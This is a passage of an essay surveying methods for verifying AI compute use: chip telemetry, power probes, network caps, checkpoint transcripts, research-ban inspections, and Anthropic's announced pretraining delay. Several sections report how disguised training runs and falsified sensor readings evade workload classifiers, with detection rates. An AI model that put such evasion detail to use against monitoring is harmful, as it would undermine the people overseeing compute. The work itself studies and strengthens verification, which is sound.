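Training leaves a regular pattern in a cluster's power draw because the chips work in step. Thousands of them compute together, exchange results, wait for the slowest and start again, roughly once a second. The cluster draws more power while the chips compute and less while they communicate, so its draw fluctuates from second to second even though the average over several minutes can stay nearly constant for weeks. Inference has no such regular pattern, because requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing.

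Electrical engineers study these pulses because they can disturb the grid. The pulses can reach hundreds of megawatts, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026). *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second.

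Training also produces far more network traffic. After each step, the machines must combine their gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the model's parameters. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. If a step lasts ten seconds, each group of machines holding a copy of the model has to send and receive about 130 gigabytes a second.

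When the same model serves users, its copies don't need to exchange data. A group of 72 chips that produces 10,000 tokens per chip each second, at two bytes per token, sends out about 1.4 megabytes a second. Traffic between groups is therefore around 100,000 times greater in training.

### Reading the chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips continuously measure their own condition, and any program on the machine can read these measurements without slowing the chip's work. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them, taken once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. None of them reveals the model, its training data or a user's text. More detailed profiling tools exist, but one used in similar research makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

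The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variability and rhythm. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees, to separate training from other work.

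The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on. It caught 98.9% of the AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, and windows longer than 15 seconds added less than a percentage point. The classifier was also at least 99% accurate on each chip model left out of its training data, provided it was trained on the other eight. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, but not from every type in use.

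Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises, retrained the classifier on them and tried again. The classifier then detected every kind of disguise it had been trained on. It detected an average of 92% across the 20 families when it had not been trained on the family being tested, but the rates for two families from the earlier rounds were 59% and 80%. For the last round, Rahman and Tajdari designed two families with full knowledge of how the previous classifier worked, and the classifier detected 87% of one and only 43% of the other.

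Rahman and Tajdari describe that case as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. It may be more likely than the comparison suggests. They have published their own classifier so that others can attack it, and a treaty partner would probably insist on examining any tool that could be used to accuse it of cheating.

Training spread over several chips was harder to disguise than training on one, because the chips have to communicate. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised multi-chip runs. This is encouraging for monitors, who care mainly about large runs, but the test runs used at most eight chips in a single machine.

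All these results assume that nobody has falsified the readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power sensor of one desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket, and in ordinary work the two readings rose and fell by almost the same number of watts. That is evidence that the sensor is accurate, but an operator who controls the software can still replace its readings with invented ones or with a recording of permitted work.

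How much the assumption matters depends on who is under suspicion. A customer who rents machines from a cloud company controls only its own programs, so the company can take the readings itself. If the suspect is the company or a government, the monitor would need a protected path from the sensor, signed messages that nobody can alter on the way, and proof that nobody has changed the monitoring program. Current chips do not provide all of this.

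### Measuring without trusting the operator

One response is to measure from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models, in training and inference, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on. Results barely changed when they kept only one in 256 measurements, so cheaper equipment might do.

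They also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise. The classifier still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four kinds when that kind was new to it. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, and adding a rule that detects the dip from the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

Someone has to install and guard an outside probe, so the monitor needs regular access to the building. The probe may also reveal too much, because other researchers have used similar signals to reconstruct a network's design and even its weights. Developers could reasonably object to a foreign inspector holding such recordings.

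Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume the worst case, in which the monitor can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. In one test, the monitor sends the chip small puzzles and times the answers, which arrive late if the chip is busy with other work. In another, the monitor fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and requests calculations on it at unpredictable moments. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late.

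The puzzles measure how heavily a chip is loaded, which could help check a claim that it is idle. They do not identify what the chip is running, and the tests used only inference as the competing work. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often the method would give a wrong answer. The continuous puzzles also slow legitimate work, and the memory test occupies most of the chip's memory.

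A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks the roughly one-second rhythm in power use during training, even as it drifts. In simulation, a meter taking two measurements a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but in a small training experiment it required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

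Their evidence is weaker than that from the chip experiments in one respect, because it does not come from measurements of a real data centre. They modelled a training cluster from published descriptions, and inference from what is known about serving software. Power companies and operators have measurements of large facilities but keep them private.

### A speed limit between machines

A monitor could also make training impractical by capping network speed between groups of chips. The cap would not apply within a group, because large models need several chips just to run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of this scheme with two rented machines, each containing two A100 chips.

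Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained two language models across the machines, one with 8 billion parameters, and the traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Inference with a text model averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image and video inference used more than text but stayed below 1 megabyte a second, the limit they propose for their setup. Image generation came closest, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second.

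That peak occurred at one image every two seconds. A service that made one image a second on the same equipment would probably exceed the limit, so the monitor would have to adjust the limit to the volume and type of work. Loading a model onto the chips before serving also exceeds the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing short bursts, or passing each model through a server that the monitor trusts.

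The experiments also included low-communication training, in which machines train separately and exchange results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the alarm easily detected.

A hard cap would have been less effective than the alarm. At 1 megabyte a second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take about 116 days to cross between the machines, compared with around an hour and a half for the run at full speed. The low-communication run's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The cap would slow ordinary training by a factor of more than 1,000 but low-communication training by only about 20. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow a determined developer by a factor of about 100, but their own figures do not support this for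 low-communication training. They acknowledge that further progress in low-communication methods could defeat the limit.

The size of the groups also matters, because a limit on communication between groups does not restrict training inside one. A group of 72 chips, each as fast as an H100, could perform about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. That is about a fiftieth of the European threshold for systemic risk, but enough to train a useful small model or fine-tune a larger one. Larger groups would make it easier to serve very large models, but would also allow larger hidden training runs.

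In the prototype, the measuring program ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to falsify. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds and did not cover every network connection. Placing the limit in separate hardware would address the falsification problem, and they point to other groups that are building such devices. Either way, the monitor has to be inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that training machines exchange data over the internal network, and that the cluster's outside traffic is modest and irregular.

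### Three hundred alarms

Even a 3% error rate produces many false alarms at a large site. If a data centre has 10,000 machines, all running permitted inference, and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of them, the monitor gets 300 false alarms per check.

The value of an alarm depends on how many machines are training. The table assumes the classifier catches 99% of training, each machine holds eight H100s, and the larger runs last 100 days at 30% utilisation.

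| Machines training, out of 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| 490 (a run of 10^25 FLOP) | 485 | 285 | 63% |
| 4,900 (a run of 10^26 FLOP) | 4,851 | 153 | 97% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of the alarms were correct, but more than 60% of the runs were training. The same classifier would give mostly false alarms in a data centre where training is rare. A run large enough to reach California's threshold in 100 days would occupy half the site and be obvious. Detection is hardest for small runs and for a regulator who screens many sites where no training takes place.

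A monitor can reduce false alarms by checking each machine repeatedly and acting only on several alarms in a row. With a check every 30 seconds, the site in the example would produce 864,000 false alarms a day. If the errors were independent, requiring five alarms in a row would reduce this to less than one a day, and a machine that was really training would still set off all five about 95% of the time, within two and a half minutes.

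Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier often makes a mistake because a certain kind of permitted work resembles training, and it will repeat the mistake for as long as that work continues. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives an extreme example. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions of their classifier, and Kimpson ran both on recordings from another experiment. The version that had learned from disguised training flagged all of the prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of the disguised runs that the first version caught.

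Some services process prompts on a dedicated pool of machines. If 300 of the 10,000 machines were in such a pool, the first version would flag the same 300 in every check, and requiring five alarms in a row would not remove any of them. The monitor would have to visit the site or learn to recognise that kind of work. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of the harmless signals at each facility, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. An operator who knew the list could use it to disguise training better.

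Watching for longer catches some disguised training, but not all of it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long training runs with the disguise that was hardest to detect, and checked each one every five minutes. Their test flagged 44% of the runs within an hour and 87% by the end of the day, with a false-alarm rate of about one run in a thousand. Nearly all of the remaining runs would have been missed even with longer watching, because their signal was too close to that of permitted work.

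Counting alarms could help detect training even when individual alarms are unreliable, but the monitor does not know a site's error rate in advance. If the rate at the example site were exactly 3% and the errors were independent, the number of false alarms would rarely differ from 300 by more than about 35, so a hundred extra machines training would be noticeable. If ordinary work there instead produced false alarms at 4%, the total would rise by 100 without any training.

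Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, and the user chooses how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that does not want to accuse its customers. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which does not by itself imply a violation. Under that approach, the acceptable error rate depends on how many investigations the inspectors can carry out.

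### From eight chips to a hundred thousand

The experiments differ in what they measured, but all of them were small.

| Signal | Largest test | What the operator could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings | 8 chips in one machine | The readings, without new protective hardware |
| Current in the chip's power cables | 1 chip | The work, but not the probe |
| Timed puzzles | 1 chip | The design assumes an untrusted chip |
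| Power supply of a whole building | Simulation only | The work, but not the meter |
| Traffic between machines | 4 chips in two machines | The measurements, in the prototype |

Rahman and Tajdari's experiments took about 117 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips can do in around four seconds, and rare errors do not show up in so little data. Kimpson ran the longest continuous test on a single chip, using a program that had learned only from permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 short episodes of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. This figure is very rough because it comes from a single event. The chip was also idle for most of the test and spent less than half an hour on ordinary text generation, so the true rate for a busy chip could be several false alarms an hour.

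A large data centre also does more kinds of work than these studies tested. Rahman and Tajdari did not test data processing or a service with many simultaneous users, which is the main form of inference in practice. They used only Nvidia chips, so their results do not cover Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left out research experiments, the largest use of compute at several developers. Many of these experiments are small training runs, and whether a monitor should treat them as violations depends on the rule, as it does for fine-tuning.

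In some ways, training should be easier to detect from the power use of a large cluster than from that of a single chip. When chips train together, their power rises and falls at the same moment, so the combined swing grows in proportion to the number of chips. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. With 100,000 chips, the training swing would therefore be about 300 times larger relative to the random background than with one chip. In tests on a single A100, the swing was only a few watts out of 370. Kimpson and colleagues attribute the deep swings of real clusters to chips waiting for one another.

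Published measurements from production systems give this some support. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference drew less power than training. Engineers have published power traces from large training jobs on H100 chips that alternate between high and low draw. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also includes a recorded trace, and notes that power draw may drop across all the chips at once while they save a copy of the model. These are records of training that the engineers already knew about. Nobody has published a test in which a classifier examined a working data centre of this size without being told what was running, so there are no error rates for that task.

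Equipment that protects the grid may weaken the power signal as clusters grow. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply that smooths the swings before they reach the grid, and an operator might install one for ordinary reasons. A meter at the edge of the site would then record smaller swings. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, though the monitor would then need access further inside the building.

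Monitoring network traffic may be easier to scale to large clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. According to a feasibility analysis, commercially available equipment could do this for more than 100,000 chips. The design exists only on paper, and it covers the cluster's outer boundary, where little of the training traffic passes.

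### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

These methods all rely on detecting the backward pass, the optimizer update or the exchange of gradients. Reinforcement learning includes these steps too, but they may be only a small part of the work, because generating the model's attempts at its tasks is physically the same as inference.

In reinforcement learning, a developer can generate the model's attempts and update its parameters on the same chips or on different ones. If the same chips alternate between the two tasks, a monitor may still notice the updates. Kimpson detected training episodes as short as about five seconds in the middle of ordinary inference. If separate machines generate the attempts, those machines never perform a backward pass, so even a perfect classifier would correctly label their work as inference.

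Counting only the chips that are visibly training can give the wrong total, because California's threshold includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. If a developer used 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and 80% of it went to generating attempts on separate machines, a monitor would count only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The real proportion varies with the task and the method, and outsiders rarely know it.

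A network limit could catch some of the training that chip signals miss. The machines that produce attempts periodically need the updated model, and at 1 megabyte a second a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks to arrive. But the rules would have to let operators load models for ordinary service, and loading a new version for users looks much like loading one for the next round of training. Fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the parameters needs even less traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name both methods as weak points but did not test either.

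Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the kinds of ordinary training in their experiments. Their accuracy figures therefore describe a form of training that made up nearly all of a model's compute until 2024 but has since made up a smaller share. To recognize reinforcement learning, the monitor would need to know whether the model's outputs go to users or are used to train the model.

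## What a computation is for: proposals for checking declared use

Even a perfect classifier could not show what a model is for. Training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and the two jobs differ at most in their code and data (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). A commercial chatbot, a military planning system and a safety experiment can run on the same machines with much the same software. Safety and capability research can be even harder to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

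Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how operators connect them and how long they run them. Nuclear inspectors can at least measure how enriched a sample is. In AI, the nearest equivalent to that sample is a copy of the model, so most proposals start by establishing which model a cluster produced and how.

### From training to purpose

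The questions a monitor might want to answer get harder from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the cluster training a model? | Power, memory and network signals |
| How large is the run? | Chip numbers, running time and utilisation |
| Which model is it? | Copies of the parameters taken during training |
| What data is the developer using? | Training records that the monitor can test |
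| What is the model for? | Internal documents, staff, tests of the model and evidence of its use |

Readings from individual chips can show that 1,000 machines are training models, but not whether the machines are working on one large run or a hundred small ones. To identify the model or its data, the monitor needs the developer's records and a way to check them.

Legislators can avoid the question of purpose by writing rules about things a monitor can measure. Shavit's examples include total training compute, whether the training text contains code for exploiting security flaws, the share of training done by reinforcement learning, and the finished model's test scores. A rule could combine these, for instance by capping the test scores of any model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on coding.

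A drawback of this substitution is that a limit on a model's biology score would restrict both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme, since a high-scoring model could help either. Baker and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that reliably checking a technical rule does not establish that the rule achieves its political aim.

### Snapshots, transcripts and recomputation

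Shavit's design combines records made by the chips with records kept by the developer. It would work as follows.

1. At random moments, built-in software (firmware) on each chip briefly stops the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the operator's storage. Because the timing is random, nobody can prepare for it.
2. The chip computes a hash of this snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It stores the hash where the operator cannot overwrite it, or sends it to the monitor.
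3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the data in the order of use and complete copies of the model at intervals, known as checkpoints. At first the monitor receives only hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each snapshot, the developer identifies the transcript of the run that produced it. The monitor picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the recorded one.
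6. Once the transcript passes, programs check it against the rules, for example by testing the model or searching its training data.

The comparison in the fifth step has to allow for small differences, because identical training on identical chips drifts apart slightly through hardware noise. If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ the recomputed one, the monitor accepts the segment when the distance between them is below a set tolerance:

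‖W − W′‖ < ε

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of them. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s exceeds it by 10^25 FLOP over 30 days. At full speed, this extra work occupies about 3,900 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,900 will hold at least one after 30 days, or about 3.7% of all the developer's chips. The chance that none of *s* randomly chosen chips holds one is (1 − 0.037)^s, which falls below 10% at 62 chips. If the limit and the excess were both 10^26 FLOP, six chips would be enough.

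The calculation counts only the work done after the developer passes the limit, because an earlier snapshot does not show that the limit was passed. The 90% guarantee therefore applies to runs that reach twice the limit, though a monitor can compensate by halving the limit it uses.

Checking the world's chips would take many more inspections. Shavit assumed a future stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors rises in proportion to the world's computing power, so with 40 million H100-equivalents, which the world may have by the end of 2026, it would be about 300, or about 30 if the limit were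 10^26 FLOP. Real runs would be easier to catch, because at 30% utilisation they occupy more than three times as many chips as they would at full utilisation.

Recomputing 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 1,000 H100s about 39 days at 30% utilisation. The developer also has to store the checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes, until the monitor has finished with them.

To protect trade secrets, Shavit proposes that both sides build a trusted cluster with no outside connection. The developer loads its data, settings and checkpoints onto the cluster, where programs check these materials and output only whether they match the hashes and comply with the rules. The monitor never handles the raw material, but rivals must trust the same machines.

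Shavit presented the system as a design with several unsolved problems, the hardest of which is checking the transcripts. That check builds on proof of learning, a technique for showing who trained a model, and other researchers soon found ways to pass the original version with false records. A developer hiding a violation would be harder to catch than someone claiming another person's model, because the developer knows the run's true history and may spend more than the run cost to forge a different one. Shavit suggests requiring developers to register a hash of the settings and training data before they begin. The snapshots would not exist yet, so developers could not prepare a false history that leads to them. The monitor could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

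Registering the data in advance may not work for reinforcement learning, because the training data includes the model's own attempts, which do not exist when training starts. Shavit noted this gap in 2023, and it has grown as reinforcement learning has taken up a larger share of training compute.

AI chips also run weather simulations and other work that produces no transcript. Shavit saw no simple way to recognise such work and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt and that the guarantee would cover only the chips the operator let the monitor check. The classifiers tested in 2026 could help decide which chips need a transcript, within the limits of their error rates.

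A verified transcript would establish which data and methods produced a model, but not what happens to the model afterwards, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them without leaving a trace.

### Reruns, sensors and network taps

Baker and colleagues consider the wider task of checking all uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, including inference. They divide it into testing whether declared work is what operators say it is and ruling out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

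One proposal is to check declared work of any kind by rerunning a sample of it. The operator would record the code, data and models behind each job, and the sample would be rerun on chips that both sides have physically secured. For inference, the monitor would feed the recorded input into the declared model and compare its answer with the recorded one. The two can differ even when the operator has declared the work honestly, so Baker and colleagues examine ways to control the variation.

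Rerunning a declared job can confirm that it is genuine, but it cannot reveal jobs that the operator left out. To find them, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which sensors such as power meters estimate how much work the data centre did, and the declared jobs must add up to that total.

Accounting for a cluster's time can be no more accurate than the estimate of how long each job should take. Suppose an operator declares that a run occupied a cluster for 100 days at 30% utilisation. If the run could have reached 40%, it would have needed only 75 days, leaving 25 days unexplained. Baker and colleagues list predicting utilisation and power draw among the open research problems, and the weak results from power meters on A100 chips suggest that such predictions will be hard.

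Network taps would read the data passing between chips, whereas the small experiment with two rented machines measured only its volume. The taps would compare this data, which includes the programs the chips run, with the declared job. A complete match would be strong evidence that the cluster did nothing else. But the taps would handle some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices, which would send the data for confidential analysis instead of showing it to a human inspector.

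These methods are part of a scheme of six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The table adds Shavit's design for comparison and shows how developed each method was when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025.

| Method | What it could establish | What it could expose | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts (Shavit) | Which runs the sampled chips worked on, and with what data | Raw records, but only inside a trusted cluster | Design |
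| Security features in chips | Which code and models each chip ran | Activity logs, analysed confidentially | Some features common, but not secure enough against states |
| Network taps | That a cluster ran only the declared work | All traffic between the chips, to the tap | Devices and analysis still to develop |
| Sensors and reruns | That declared jobs are genuine and account for all the work | Code, data and models, inside a trusted cluster | Sensors and tests still to develop |
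| Whistleblowers | Undeclared work, false declarations and intentions | Whatever staff disclose | Ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | The same | Whatever staff reveal | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | The same | Whatever an agency can obtain | In use, but hard for third parties to check |

Chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error, but they depend on suppliers that a rival state may not trust, and insecure chips might have to be replaced. External devices could be added to some existing chips, although the strongest taps would need new hardware next to the chips.

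The layers are less independent than the scheme suggests, because both taps and sensors would probably need trusted clusters to analyse the data. A flaw in the design of those clusters could weaken both.

Baker and colleagues consulted 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. They still expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done. Early versions of proof of learning also looked plausible until other researchers attacked them.

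The methods that rely on people need no new technology, and only they can provide direct evidence of intentions. Their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Why research is harder to check than run size

Intentions matter most when a rule limits research instead of the size of a run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from a proposed treaty that would halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The treaty would restrict both chips and research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers keep building stronger models with the permitted chips. Scher leaves open which research the treaty should ban. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted the treaty.

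AI research can use very little computing power. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s need about 8 kilowatts and would finish 10^21 FLOP in about five days at 30% utilisation. A run at California's threshold is 100,000 times larger. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of eight H100s.

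A regulator can also check a computation's size against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without knowing its purpose. But enforcing a ban on certain research requires someone to judge whether an experiment tests a forbidden idea, and the same small training run might test a new algorithm, reproduce a published result or teach a student.

A monitor has a better chance of detecting larger experiments. Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and some of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales. A secret project to advance the frontier would therefore probably need more chips as it went on. How strongly a shortage of compute slows research is still in dispute.

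Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review assisted by AI | Controlled work environments |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training for new methods | Allowing only approved models |
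| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Securing algorithms and data |

The items are ranked only within each group, by an informal judgement of costs and benefits without scores or tests, so the ranking cannot be used to compare items from different groups. Five of the 28 items, including public statements by leaders, would make violations less likely but not verify anything.

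Reviewing the code of large training runs ranks first among the five mechanisms for declared chips, because a secret project would eventually have a reason to use monitored clusters. It might develop an algorithm on a few hidden chips and then need a large data centre to train a model with it. If inspectors found an algorithm there that nobody had published or declared, they would have evidence of secret research. The method cannot catch a project that also has a hidden cluster large enough for the training. Classifying what chips are doing from signals such as power draw ranks fourth. Scher expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research to be too complicated to enforce that way.

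Scher favours automated review of declared organisations' code and experiment logs. The reviewing program might tell inspectors only that some code contains a new training algorithm, without showing them the code. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the program receives all the code and that nobody can trick it.

Several of the human methods have precedents. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and visit any facility in a member state at short notice. No state has used the right to a short-notice inspection, so its value in a dispute is unknown. American intelligence agencies have long used polygraphs, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

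Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough for interviews and whistleblowing to reach many of them. AI systems may soon do much of their work. A secret project would then need fewer people who could report it, and copies of an AI researcher are harder to find than human researchers. Scher therefore considers hidden data centres the most difficult problem, since they could be used both to test ideas and to run the AI systems that propose them.

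The same powers could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Searches and monitoring of researchers' devices would need much stricter safeguards than a whistleblower programme would. However, Scher guesses that a legal ban alone would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most companies and people obey the law. That estimate is speculative and depends on whether violators expect punishment.

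### Anthropic's delayed training run

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development and said that leading laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Five months later, the company announced a slowdown of its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while other research continued. He said the delay was meant to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights against theft, and that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

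To believe this account, an outsider has to accept that no such run began in November or December, that one would otherwise have begun, and that Anthropic spent the time on security and alignment. Physical evidence is relevant mainly to the first claim.

Satellite images would probably show nothing unusual. Anthropic did not shut down a data centre, and the chips it had set aside for the run could do experiments, post-training or inference instead, so the buildings would stay warm and keep drawing power throughout the delay. Anthropic also rents nearly all of its compute, so an observer would first have to find out which machines it was using.

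A power meter beside the right cluster might detect the start of a very large synchronised job in January. The reading would not show what the job was, or that Anthropic had once planned it for November. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and was moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Power readings could not show whether Anthropic would have made the move anyway, because the chips would do the same work either way.

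The best public evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that no outsider saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is complete. It still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei's essay agrees with the prospectus, but both come from Anthropic.

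Shavit's scheme could test part of the claim if Anthropic's chips used it. Snapshots from November and December would have to match declared transcripts, so hiding a large pretraining run that started early under another name would require a false transcript or a gap in the logs. The scheme would provide no evidence of the original plan, so an investigator would also need earlier schedules, budgets and messages, and access to the staff who wrote them.

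Some outsiders already have access of this kind. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, but checking when a run started doesn't seem to require any of these. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company wants evaluators' access to extend to training and safeguards.

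METR could therefore probably compare the old and new schedules with records of what the clusters did. Publishing the evidence would be harder. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can redact narrow categories of information. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. If such details were redacted, the public might learn METR's conclusion but not the dates and chip counts behind it.

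There are already signs of this difficulty. On 5 November, METR reported on work it did inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The review ended before the delayed run was due to start, although it may have overlapped with the decision to postpone it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that laboratories are not giving evaluators all the access they promised because they have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators.

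*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators and independent testing, and would limit the pace of development. The evaluators would check whether safety practices operate as companies describe them. The law would turn Anthropic's voluntary arrangement into a duty for every frontier company. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had similarly told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

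Even a fully verified delay might have little effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the postponed run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimated effect is small mainly because research continues while pretraining is postponed, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates it.

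Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. The same forecasters estimate that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The rule would also be much harder to check, because safety, security and alignment work is exempt. The same model could run similar permitted and prohibited experiments on the same chips in the same week. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who might judge which work is exempt, but nobody who would check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model.

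## Training spread over many sites: demonstrations and engineering estimates

Satellite images, power readings and inspections each cover one site at a time, so they work best when a developer trains its model in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of dividing a training run among several sites, which policy debates often confuse. In multi-site training, which the paper calls distributed, one company links large data centres. In internet training, which it calls decentralised, many contributors pool small clusters over ordinary internet connections. Both use the same techniques, but they cause different problems for a monitor.

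### Why the sites must exchange updates

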